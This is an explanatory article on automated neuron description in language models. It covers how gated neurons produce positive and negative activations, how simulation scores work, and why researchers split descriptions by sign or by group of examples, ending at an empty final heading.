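# Giving one neuron several descriptions: splits by sign and by group of examples

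## Neurons, activations and descriptions

Automated neuron description is a technique in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use other language models to describe them. One model reads passages that a neuron responds to strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. Most pipelines write only one description per neuron, according to Feldhus and Kopf's survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and some newer pipelines write more than one description.

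### What a neuron computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the model's working state at that point in the text. It has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. The vector passes through a stack of layers that each add to it, which is why researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

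In its plain form a neuron has two vectors of its own. It compares the input vector with the current state x by taking their dot product: multiply matching entries, then add up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, then gives the activation:

activation = ReLU(input vector · x)

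The activation multiplies the output vector, and the model adds the result to the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reserve the word "neuron" for the number that comes straight out of the nonlinear function. Their reason is that the function acts on each of these numbers separately, which makes it more likely that each one means something by itself. A plain neuron is either at zero or positive. (GELU, a smoother cousin of ReLU, dips slightly below zero, but never far.)

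Llama and most other current models use a gated form with three vectors. It goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who replaced the single dot product with a product of two and cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the model the same size. Prediction improved a little. Held-out log-perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with the variant known as SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation to offer and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated form, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on activation sparsity that lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. Its neurons compute

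activation = SiLU(gate vector · x) × (input vector · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z, SiLU returns nearly z. For strongly negative z it returns nearly zero, and it never falls below about −0.28. The gate factor therefore works roughly like a volume knob. The input factor has no nonlinear function around it at all, so nothing stops it from being negative.

For example, suppose the gate vector is (1, 1) and the input vector is (1, −1). At one token the state x is (2, 1). The gate product is 2 + 1 = 3, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, and the input product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is about 2.86. At another token x is (1, 2). The gate product is again 3, but the input product is 1 − 2 = −1, so the activation is about −2.86, which has the same magnitude as the first but the opposite sign.

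A neuron's activation scales its output vector, so a positive activation adds that vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compares the output vector with the vectors for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely to come next and which it makes less likely. A negative activation reverses these effects.

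Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an idealised case. Suppose the gate vector matches states in which a verb should come next, while the input and output vectors both point in the direction that stands for the word "review". If a verb is due and the state already leans towards "review", the activation is positive and the neuron pushes further that way. If a verb is due and the state leans away from "review", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes further away. The two signs have opposite effects here, and yet they belong to one recognisable function, which is to strengthen whatever leaning is already there. (A gated neuron has four possible combinations of signs, counting the small negative values that SiLU lets through.)

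Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both the input vector and the output vector changes the sign of a neuron's activation but not its effect on the model. Which side of a gated neuron counts as "positive" is thus an accident of training, so a pipeline has no principled reason to describe only that side. The habit of doing so comes from plain neurons. Feldhus and Kopf, who write out the two-matrix formula, count a neuron as activated only if its value is above zero. This is sensible for ReLU, but it would class the token with activation −2.86 in the example above as one that did not activate the neuron.

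A negative activation is also easy to confuse with a negative pre-activation, the value that goes into the nonlinear function. A plain neuron with a negative pre-activation is off or nearly off, whereas a gated neuron with a strongly negative activation is on and subtracting.

### From exemplars to a score

Most pipelines follow the scheme from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the first large study to write one description for every neuron of a model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, adapted the scheme for the gated neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, 458,752 in all.

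A description is a short statement, in ordinary language, of what makes a neuron activate. A language model called the explainer writes it from exemplars, the text excerpts on which the neuron reaches its most extreme activations, with the strongly activating tokens marked. For the positive side of neuron 8883 in layer 31, the exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian remark about black holes. They share no topic. Choi and colleagues had the explainer write several candidate descriptions. Of the five they print for this neuron, one mentions technical information and official documentation, another stability and reliability, a third "specific delimited terms", and a fourth capital letters such as A and B. The fifth mentions word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB", along with a Cyrillic equivalent,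 and it fits the exemplars. The shareholders will be "ABLE" to obtain a copy, the bug report has the status "NOTABUG", the Italian remark contains "stabilito", and the Russian word for sets contains the same two letters in Cyrillic.

To choose among candidate descriptions without a human reader, the pipeline uses another language model, the simulator. Given a description and a piece of text, but not the neuron's activations, the simulator predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. For instance, given the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", it predicts a number for each of the sentence's eight tokens. Choi and colleagues ran their simulator on 25 excerpts that the explainer had not been given, the 20 with the strongest activations and 5 picked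 at random. The random excerpts penalize descriptions so broad that they predict activity everywhere.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the simulator's predictions s and the real activations a, taken over all the tokens t in these excerpts:

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The score depends only on the pattern of the values, so if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 5, 0, the score is still 1. If it predicts 0, 5, 5, 0, the false alarm on the second token lowers the score to 0.58.

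For neuron 8883, the fragment description scored 0.86, the capital-letters description scored 0.28, and the other three scored 0.08 or less. The method worked as intended here, since the top-scoring description is specific and a reader can check it by eye.

Smaller gaps in score are less reliable. For another neuron, the automated description was technical terms related to reinforcement learning (a way of training AI systems by reward), and it scored 0.83. A human expert's description also said the neuron responds to reinforcement learning terms but listed different examples, and it scored 0.74. The two descriptions seem too similar in meaning to explain a gap of 0.09. Feldhus and Kopf raise the more general worry that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect its skill at matching patterns as much as the quality of the description. Choi and colleagues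 fine-tuned their simulator on machine-written descriptions, and they concede that it could have learned links between wording and activation that a human reader would not recognise.

### Several meanings in one neuron

All of this assumes that there is one thing to describe. A polysemantic neuron activates for several things with no shared meaning, so it may not have a simple description, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) remark in *Automated Interpretability*, lecture notes on the Bills study. For example, a neuron might activate at 10 on a token about dice, at 10 on a token about poetry, and at 0 on two others. Given the description "dice", a perfect simulator predicts 10 on the dice token and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is 0.58, the same as for the false alarm above, although this description is incomplete rather than wrong.

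The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in small artificial networks that a model can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm when each feature is rare, because two of them seldom occur together. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which responds both to a feature of Python code and to a feature of romance novels. Hardly any text is both, and the rest of the residual stream shows which kind of text it is, so the model can use the same neurons for both with almost no loss.

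*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. Some neurons that look mixed may not be. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested 407 words with more than one sense, such as "bank", in nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two uses of the same word in different senses consistently activated more neurons in common than two different words with the same sense. Most of the shared neurons respond to the word form, whatever it means. Neuron 8883 is an example. A single description about two letters covers nearly all its exemplars, but someone who sorted them by topic would find finance, astronomy and software, and might well call the neuron polysemantic.

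In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from faceted ones. A basic test for polysemanticity is to cluster the texts that strongly activate a neuron. One clear group is evidence of a single meaning, but several groups are ambiguous, because they may be related. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons may yield three groups, but it is faceted, because the groups share a meaning, cutlery. A neuron that activates for dice and for poetry is polysemantic, because its groups share no meaning. One word describes the cutlery neuron correctly, and three descriptions would only add detail. A single description of the dice and poetry neuron has to be either a list or too vague to be useful.

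Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is subjective, because nobody has worked out what it means for two things to have shared meaning, and they leave making it precise to future work. Dice and poetry could both go under "pastimes", and a fluent language model will nearly always produce such a heading if prompted for one. Whether a neuron needs one description or several therefore depends in part on how general a description can be and still count as one.

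### Two ways to divide a neuron

A neuron can be given several descriptions by splitting its behaviour by sign, also called polarity. The pipeline collects the most positive and the most negative exemplars separately and describes each set. This takes little more work than running the same procedure twice, and the dividing line is objective, because the two sides push the residual stream in opposite directions. But the split always gives two descriptions, however many meanings the neuron has, and two meanings, such as dice and poetry, may well both be on the positive side.

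The alternative is to split by group of examples. The pipeline sorts exemplars, or candidate descriptions of them, into groups and writes a description for each. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts what a neuron responds to into distinct "semantic modes", on the grounds that a single description tends to be a vague generalisation. Grouping can in principle provide a description for each of a neuron's meanings, however many it has. But it requires choices that splitting by sign avoids, such as what makes two exemplars similar and how many groups to allow. A poor choice can divide a cutlery neuron's exemplars into three groups, or put exemplars about dice and poetry in the same group.

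A pipeline can do both. It can also start from a neuron's weights instead of its exemplars. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weight vectors into several directions, each tied to a small set of tokens, and describe each direction separately. With any of these pipelines, the descriptions may recover the meanings that the neuron actually mixes, or they may only divide its exemplars into neat groups. Telling which has happened depends on how the set of descriptions is scored. For the dice and poetry neuron, "dice" and "poetry" get 0.58 each when scored separately, but 1 when scored together with a prediction of 10 wherever either applies. However, a long enough list of descriptions will match almost any set of activations, so a fair score has to rise when a pipeline finds the second meaning, but not simply because it writes more descriptions.

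## One description per neuron, and early doubts, 2016 to 2023

Researchers knew that a single neuron can respond to several kinds of input years before they used language models to write descriptions. Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers, where a person can often see at a glance what a neuron's strongest examples have in common. One description per neuron became the norm between 2016 and 2023, and many of the objections to it date from the same years. The models studied then were small by current standards, and newer pipelines have replaced most of the methods.

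### Neurons in image networks

Activation maximisation draws a picture of what a neuron in an image network responds to. It starts from random pixels and keeps adjusting their colours to raise the neuron's activation. It produces one picture per neuron, often with odd colours and fragments of objects that do not fit together. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) blamed these flaws on the assumption that each neuron detects only one type of thing. The neuron for the class "grocery store" has to activate for both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park, and a single picture cannot be both.

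They therefore sorted a neuron's images into groups first. For each class neuron, they took about 1,300 training images of the class and represented each image by the 4,096 numbers that a late layer of the network computes for it. They compressed these to two dimensions and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to find ten groups. Then they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and started the optimisation from that average instead of from random pixels. For the grocery store neuron, this gave separate pictures of produce, a cashier and a shopfront.

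Those groups share a meaning, so the neuron is faceted, like the cutlery neuron. Neurons before the final layer were harder to judge. The visualisation of one neuron in the sixth of eight layers looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. Even after trying two other visualisation methods, they could not tell whether the neuron stood for that idea, mixed several things, or only looked mixed because their groups were impure. They also had to set the number of groups by hand, and called finding the true number an important open question.

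Other researchers used words instead of pictures to describe neurons. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, relied on a collection of images in which people had labelled the pixels with concepts such as "water". It marked the pixels where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and picked the one concept whose pixels overlapped most with the marked ones. It measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept divided by the number that are either. Suppose a neuron has 200 marked pixels, made up of all 100 dog pixels and all 100 car pixels in the collection. The description "dog" has an IoU of 100/200, or 0.5. "Dog OR car" has an IoU of 1, but Network Dissection could not produce that description.

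Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to formulas with OR, AND and NOT. Their search kept the ten best formulas so far, extended each with one more concept, scored the results and repeated. They tried it on 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network for recognising scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had described one neuron as "bullring", but the neuron responded to sports fields in general. Its longer formula also included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and excluded football fields.

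A neuron whose formula contains an OR may still have a single meaning. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% polysemantic. One of the others had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects seem unrelated, but all three have vertical rails. The collection had no label for vertical rails, so the search combined labels for objects that have them. Of the 88 neurons they judged meaningful, 28 were of this kind. A language model that writes descriptions avoids this problem because it isn't limited to a fixed set of labels, but someone still has to decide whether the items on a list belong together.

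Formulas like these remain in use. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) ranks them among the most effective ways to capture superposition in a neuron, though they capture it only partly. One weakness is that a formula's score tends to rise with its length. When Mu and Andreas applied the method to a small language network, the scores were still rising past 30 concepts.

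Both methods used only a neuron's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that these show only a small part of what a neuron does. They used k-means to divide a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and searched for a formula of three concepts for each range. The five formulas for one neuron described streets in more and more specific settings, while those for another included windmills, closets and amusement parks.

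The lowest activation range usually had no meaning. In ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges received formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and so did every range of an untrained network, whose activations are random. These formulas had the highest IoU, averaging 0.27 against 0.09 for the top range, presumably because both the colours and the weak activations cover so much of every image. The average over all five ranges was 0.15, nearly double the 0.08 for single formulas of the same length, but the least informative formulas accounted for most of the increase. Any score that averages over a set of descriptions can be inflated by uninformative ones in the same way.

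La Rosa and colleagues also tested a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative. Values near zero fell into the middle range, and 95% of the middle ranges received the uninformative colour formulas, compared with 5% of both the most negative and the most positive ranges. Strongly negative activations therefore matched specific concepts about as often as strongly positive ones, an early hint that the negative side of a neuron can have its own meaning.

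When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges, they judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the highest activations. They call these judgements subjective and the numbers only an indication. Their test is also stricter, because unrelated concepts have more chances to appear in five formulas than in one. Even so, a description based on the top 0.5% of activations leaves out much of a neuron's behaviour.

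### One neuron, four datasets

Language researchers had meanwhile been matching individual neurons with sentiment, syntax and particular sequences of words, as *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts. Their usual evidence was a list of the sentences that most activated a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much such a list depends on where the sentences come from.

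The Google team passed 624,712 sentences through BERT, a Google language model that was widely used at the time. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the team took the 768-number vector that BERT's last layer computes at a marker token in front of the text. Researchers commonly use this vector to represent the whole sentence. The team called each entry a neuron, but these entries are not units of an MLP layer, so the results apply to MLP neurons only by analogy.

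For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton or an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described someone pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A reader could confidently describe the neuron from any one of these lists, but the three descriptions would be unrelated.

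To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set came from the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or a random sample. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions, and 4 of 29 random samples. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than any other direction. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

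The paper traces the effect to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the top sentences from each dataset come from different regions. Second, sentences with similar vectors within a region have similar content, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Third, people see patterns that are not there. The most generous annotator reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

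Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The team checked whether the frequency of a word rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. A list of ten top sentences is a poor way to find such a trend, since those sentences may have something more obvious in common.

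Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to use several datasets. This is sound advice for writing a single description, but it does not settle how many descriptions a neuron needs. Someone who pooled the datasets and sorted neuron 221's top sentences would get groups of song questions, dated events and people taking things out of pockets. These groups could reflect separate meanings of the neuron, or only the differences between text from Quora, Wikipedia and fiction.

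### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

In May 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time, to read top examples and describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Their study made one short description per neuron the standard format.

They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and drew each neuron's examples from the 20 pieces that activated it most. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical description, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

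The simulation scores were low. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10, and OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the "vast majority" of the descriptions score poorly. About 1,700 neurons, just over half a percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues took such a score to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top exemplars, but they added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers and fell further when the team described larger models.

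A low score does not show whether the explainer missed something, the simulator misread a good description, or no short description of the neuron exists. GPT-4's descriptions were part of the problem, since human descriptions were better and more capable explainers scored higher on average. Scores also improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. But Bills and colleagues also noted that even a better explainer might fail to describe some neurons briefly, because those neurons might be highly polysemantic or represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

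They tested a way around this by changing what they described instead of writing more descriptions. They started with a random direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and had GPT-4 describe it. They then held the simulator's predictions fixed, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched them better, and repeated both steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Part of this gain comes from optimising the directions for the same score used to judge them. Still, the gap between 0.147 and 0.718, with the same explainer and simulator, suggests that much of the problem was with the neurons.

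Scores also depended on the choice of excerpts. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht present this as a way to test the method as if polysemanticity were already solved. If a neuron's strongest excerpts all show one of its meanings, a description of that meaning can score well even if the neuron has other meanings that appear only at weaker activations, because a few random excerpts will seldom include them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions with scores of 0.8 or more and found that they covered only half of the text that activated the neurons.

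### A graph instead of a sentence

In *Neuron to Graph* (2023), Foote, Nanda and colleagues tried a format that does not require one statement to cover all of a neuron's triggers. For each exemplar, their program finds the token with the highest activation. It removes the other tokens, then restores the preceding ones one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. Next it blanks out each remaining token in turn to see which ones the neuron depends on. A small language model proposes substitutes for those tokens, and the program keeps any new version that still activates the neuron at more than half strength.

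The program stores the results as a tree. The first level holds the tokens on which the neuron activates, and the branches below each token hold the words that must come before it. For example, one neuron in the second layer activates on "except" when a word such as "everyone" precedes it. To predict activations on new text, the program looks up each token in the tree and checks whether the preceding words match a branch, so it needs no simulator. For display, it merges identical tokens at each level and draws the tree as a graph.

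The graph of a polysemantic neuron often splits into disconnected pieces. Foote and colleagues show one with three pieces, for variations on a Dutch phrase (*de betrokken*), an English one ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish one (*kollegers berättigade*). Nobody had to set the number of pieces in advance. It would be hard to write a sentence saying what these phrases have in common, but the graph shows all of them.

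But the program matches exact tokens, so it cannot group different words by shared meaning. The cutlery neuron's graph could also have three separate pieces, and it would not show that this neuron is faceted and the other one polysemantic. Matching exact tokens works best near the input, where neurons tend to respond to a few specific words. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all the neurons in a six-layer model, using half of each neuron's 20 top excerpts, and tested them on the other half. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that the graph predicted. F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last, though a plain table of activating tokens did worse throughout, falling from 0.53 to 0.27. The model used an activation function that makes polysemantic neurons less common, and Foote and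 colleagues expected the graphs to capture less in ordinary models.

### How one sentence fails

A single sentence about a mixed neuron tends either to be so broad that it covers much that does not activate the neuron, or to name only the most common meaning and omit the rest. According to the contribution notes to the study by Bills and colleagues, team member Leo Gao first noticed that GPT-4's descriptions were "overly broad". Nearly three years later, *NeuronScope* reports the same problem with single descriptions.

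The simulation score can penalize a vague description more than one that omits a meaning. For example, a neuron might activate at 10 on three tokens about dice and one about poetry, and at 0 on six others, including one about chess and one about fishing. The vague description "pastimes" predicts activity on six tokens, two of them wrongly, and scores 0.67. The description "dice" misses the poetry token but scores 0.80, so a pipeline that keeps the better of the two will choose "dice" and count the neuron as well explained. "Dice or poetry" would score 1, but it combines two descriptions, much like the formulas of Mu and Andreas. Omitting the second meaning lowers the score less when that meaning is rarer in the scored text. With ten tokens about dice, one about poetry and twenty on which the neuron is inactive, "dice" scores 0.93.

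## A description for each sign: Transluce's Llama database, October 2024

Seventeen months after Bills and colleagues gave every neuron of GPT-2 XL one description, Choi and colleagues at Transluce released a database with two for every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. The database has 917,504 descriptions for 458,752 neurons. Choi and colleagues wanted descriptions good and cheap enough for people to search a whole model in ordinary language. They split the descriptions by sign because Llama's gated neurons, unlike GPT-2's plain ones, can have strongly negative activations, not because some neurons are polysemantic. A pipeline that used only the highest activations would have missed the negative ones.

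### Two sets of exemplars

Choi and colleagues took text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and from 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used both because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model that was first trained on web text. Each excerpt is up to 95 tokens long, and the first 30 are always Llama's standard opening for a chat. A web excerpt therefore has up to 65 tokens of its own, which the model processes as if a user had typed them. Choi and colleagues divided the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for final tests.

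For each neuron, the pipeline separately collects the excerpts with the highest activations and those with the most negative activations. It then treats the two sets as if they came from different neurons. The explainer receives excerpts from only one set, and its candidate descriptions and their scores don't depend on the other.

Bills and colleagues had presented each exemplar to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each paired with its activation. Choi and colleagues suspected that the numbers made the text hard for a language model to follow. They left the text whole and put double curly braces around the strongly activating tokens, adapting the threshold so that every prompt has at least three marked tokens. Each prompt also includes, as an example, one of 19 solved practice puzzles that Bills and colleagues had written.

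The simpler prompt worked better. Descriptions scored lower when the prompt paired tokens with numbers, included more solved examples, or told the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suggest that extra examples and explicit reasoning make the candidates less varied, which hurts a pipeline that keeps only the best one. They admit this cannot explain why extra examples lowered the score even when the explainer wrote only one candidate.

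### Choosing one description from 25

The explainer writes 25 candidates for each sign of each neuron, or about 23 million. To vary them, the pipeline changes the number of exemplars in the prompt, between 10 and 20, and draws a different selection each time. A simulator then scores every candidate. The method of Bills and colleagues was too slow for this because it uses a large model and a long prompt, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly.

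A simulator should be trained on accurate descriptions, but Choi and colleagues needed a simulator to identify them, so they trained theirs in two rounds. In the first, they trained it on randomly chosen candidate descriptions for 2,109 neurons. They used this rough simulator to choose the best candidate for each of 2,000 other neurons, then trained a second simulator on those descriptions. They used the second simulator to score the candidates for the database.

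The scoring excerpts come from the second part of the corpus and also differ by sign. The pipeline scores each candidate description on 5 random excerpts and on those with the most positive or most negative activations, depending on which side it describes. The simulator uses the same scale for both signs, so a 10 on the negative side presumably stands for a strongly negative activation. The pipeline keeps only the candidate with the highest simulation score out of 25.

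Choi and colleagues also improved the explainer by distillation, which means training a model on the best outputs of another model or of its own earlier version. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it on the best ones. The original model would have needed about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned model's score with 50. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the database, and it scored slightly higher still. The descriptions in the database come from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini because they could run that model faster than the Llama explainer.

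Writing the candidates cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron for both signs. Transluce released the descriptions and the code. The code's guide, *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, divides the pipeline into the same three steps: generating exemplars, generating descriptions and scoring the descriptions.

In most layers, the most common scores were close to 0.5 or higher, whereas those in Bills and colleagues' study of GPT-2 were near 0. The two studies used different subject models, texts and simulators, so the improvement does not all come from better descriptions. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, then rose again. In layers 14 to 18, and again in layers 30 and 31, the scores had two peaks, which may mean that these layers contain one group of neurons that are easy to describe and another that are hard. Choi and colleagues pooled the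 two signs in their layer averages, so the averages do not show whether a neuron's negative side is as easy to describe as its positive side.

### Against a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared the explainer's descriptions with a human expert's. Four experts each described several neurons, and the one with the consistently highest scores, who was also one of the study's authors, then described 100 more. For each neuron, the expert described either the positive or the negative side, chosen at random. The expert read the same exemplars as the explainer, could test wordings on the simulator, and wrote about three versions per neuron in an average of 3.6 minutes. For both the expert and the explainer, Choi and colleagues picked the version that scored best on the second part of the corpus and tested it on the third.

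The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the automated one scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The fine-tuned simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have biased it towards them, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with a larger Llama model that they had only prompted. The averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. The advantage is therefore still there but small, and the explainer had 25 attempts to the expert's three. Because the same descriptions averaged 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, an average score means little unless one knows which simulator produced it.

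This is good evidence that the pipeline can describe one side of a neuron about as well as a careful person. It doesn't show whether a neuron needs two descriptions, because the expert saw only one side of each neuron. Someone who saw both sets of exemplars might have written one description for some neurons and two for others.

### The West coast and the East coast

Choi and colleagues say that the positive and negative sides of a neuron are often related, though they give no count. Their main example is a neuron they label "West/East coast". The excerpts with its most negative activations mention a first stop in Portland on a trip to the Pacific Northwest, new homes in Kent, Washington, the Chinook fisheries of Puget Sound, and a view of the Strait of Juan de Fuca. Those with its most positive activations mention ski routes in the eastern Sierra, beers from the east coast, and a time stamp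 ending in "-0500", the UTC offset for standard time in New York.

The label is attractive because it combines two lists into one geographical contrast, but the excerpts don't quite fit it. All four negative excerpts are about the far north-west of the United States, with nothing from Los Angeles or San Francisco. The eastern Sierra is in California, so the positive side may respond to "east" in general rather than to the East coast. Someone who read only the negative excerpts would probably write "places in the Pacific Northwest", which is accurate but doesn't suggest a contrast. The pipeline has the same limitation because its explainer always works from one side at a time. It can produce two descriptions that happen to be opposites, but it has no step that could detect the opposition.

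The formula for a gated neuron suggests how such a contrast could arise. A strong activation of either sign usually needs a large positive gate product, and the input product then determines the sign. Suppose the gate vector matches mentions of American places and the input vector represents a scale from west to east. The activation would then be positive for Boston, negative for Seattle, and close to zero for a sentence about cooking.

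The formula doesn't require the two ends to be opposite in meaning. Suppose the relevant part of the state has two entries, and the input vector is (1, −1). If the first entry stands for "east" and the second for "west", the neuron contrasts the two. But the entries could instead stand for newspapers and words that introduce a list, which are unrelated. The arithmetic would be the same, and the two sides would still have exactly opposite effects on the residual stream. A model short of dimensions may well use a neuron this way, since newspapers and lists are rarely both relevant to the same token.

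One way to tell the two cases apart would be to test intermediate inputs. On a true scale from west to east, Chicago should produce a weak activation, between those for Seattle and Boston. Newspapers and lists have no such midpoint. Top exemplars can't distinguish the two cases because they come only from the extremes.

A later study by Transluce and Stanford researchers gives some idea of how varied the pairs are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that help the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training, choose between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They list the neurons that contributed most, with both descriptions from the 2024 database, although Choi and colleagues wrote those for the chat version. Six of the pairs, slightly shortened, are:

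| Neuron | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, 5918 | "each", "one", "every one" and similar terms | phrases containing "none of" or "none" |
| Layer 18, 11739 | the word "they" | the pronoun "I" |
| Layer 20, 7715 | "there" in introductions | the word "exist" and its variations |
| Layer 31, 11276 | the token "I" | occurrences of "I" |
| Layer 25, 8600 | the term "Times" | words that introduce lists or examples |
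| Layer 31, 5187 | "There", "Here" | the word "G" in the context of train stations |

"Each" and "none" are opposites, much like the two coasts. "They" and "I" contrast less exactly. "There" and "exist" express the same idea, and neuron 11276 has nearly the same description for both signs. The last two pairs look unrelated. These examples show that a neuron's two signs don't always differ in meaning. But these neurons all matter for one grammatical task, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of pair is in the whole model.

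Some pairs look unrelated only because the descriptions are poor. For neuron 13476 in layer 30, the database's description of the positive side mentions names of scholars, and that of the negative side mentions a word associated with actions. Arora and colleagues read the exemplars and found that the positive side activates at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", and the negative side on plural verbs and nouns in other languages, such as the German "werden". Two people joined by "and" take a plural verb, so both sides relate to the plural, which neither description mentions. Both sides of neuron 10537 in layer 29 activate before forms of the verb "to be", the positive side before the Dutch "zijn" and the negative side before the Italian "siano" and the English "'m". In both cases, the explainer ran separately on each side and missed a link that a reader found by comparing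 the two sets of exemplars.

### What the scores leave out

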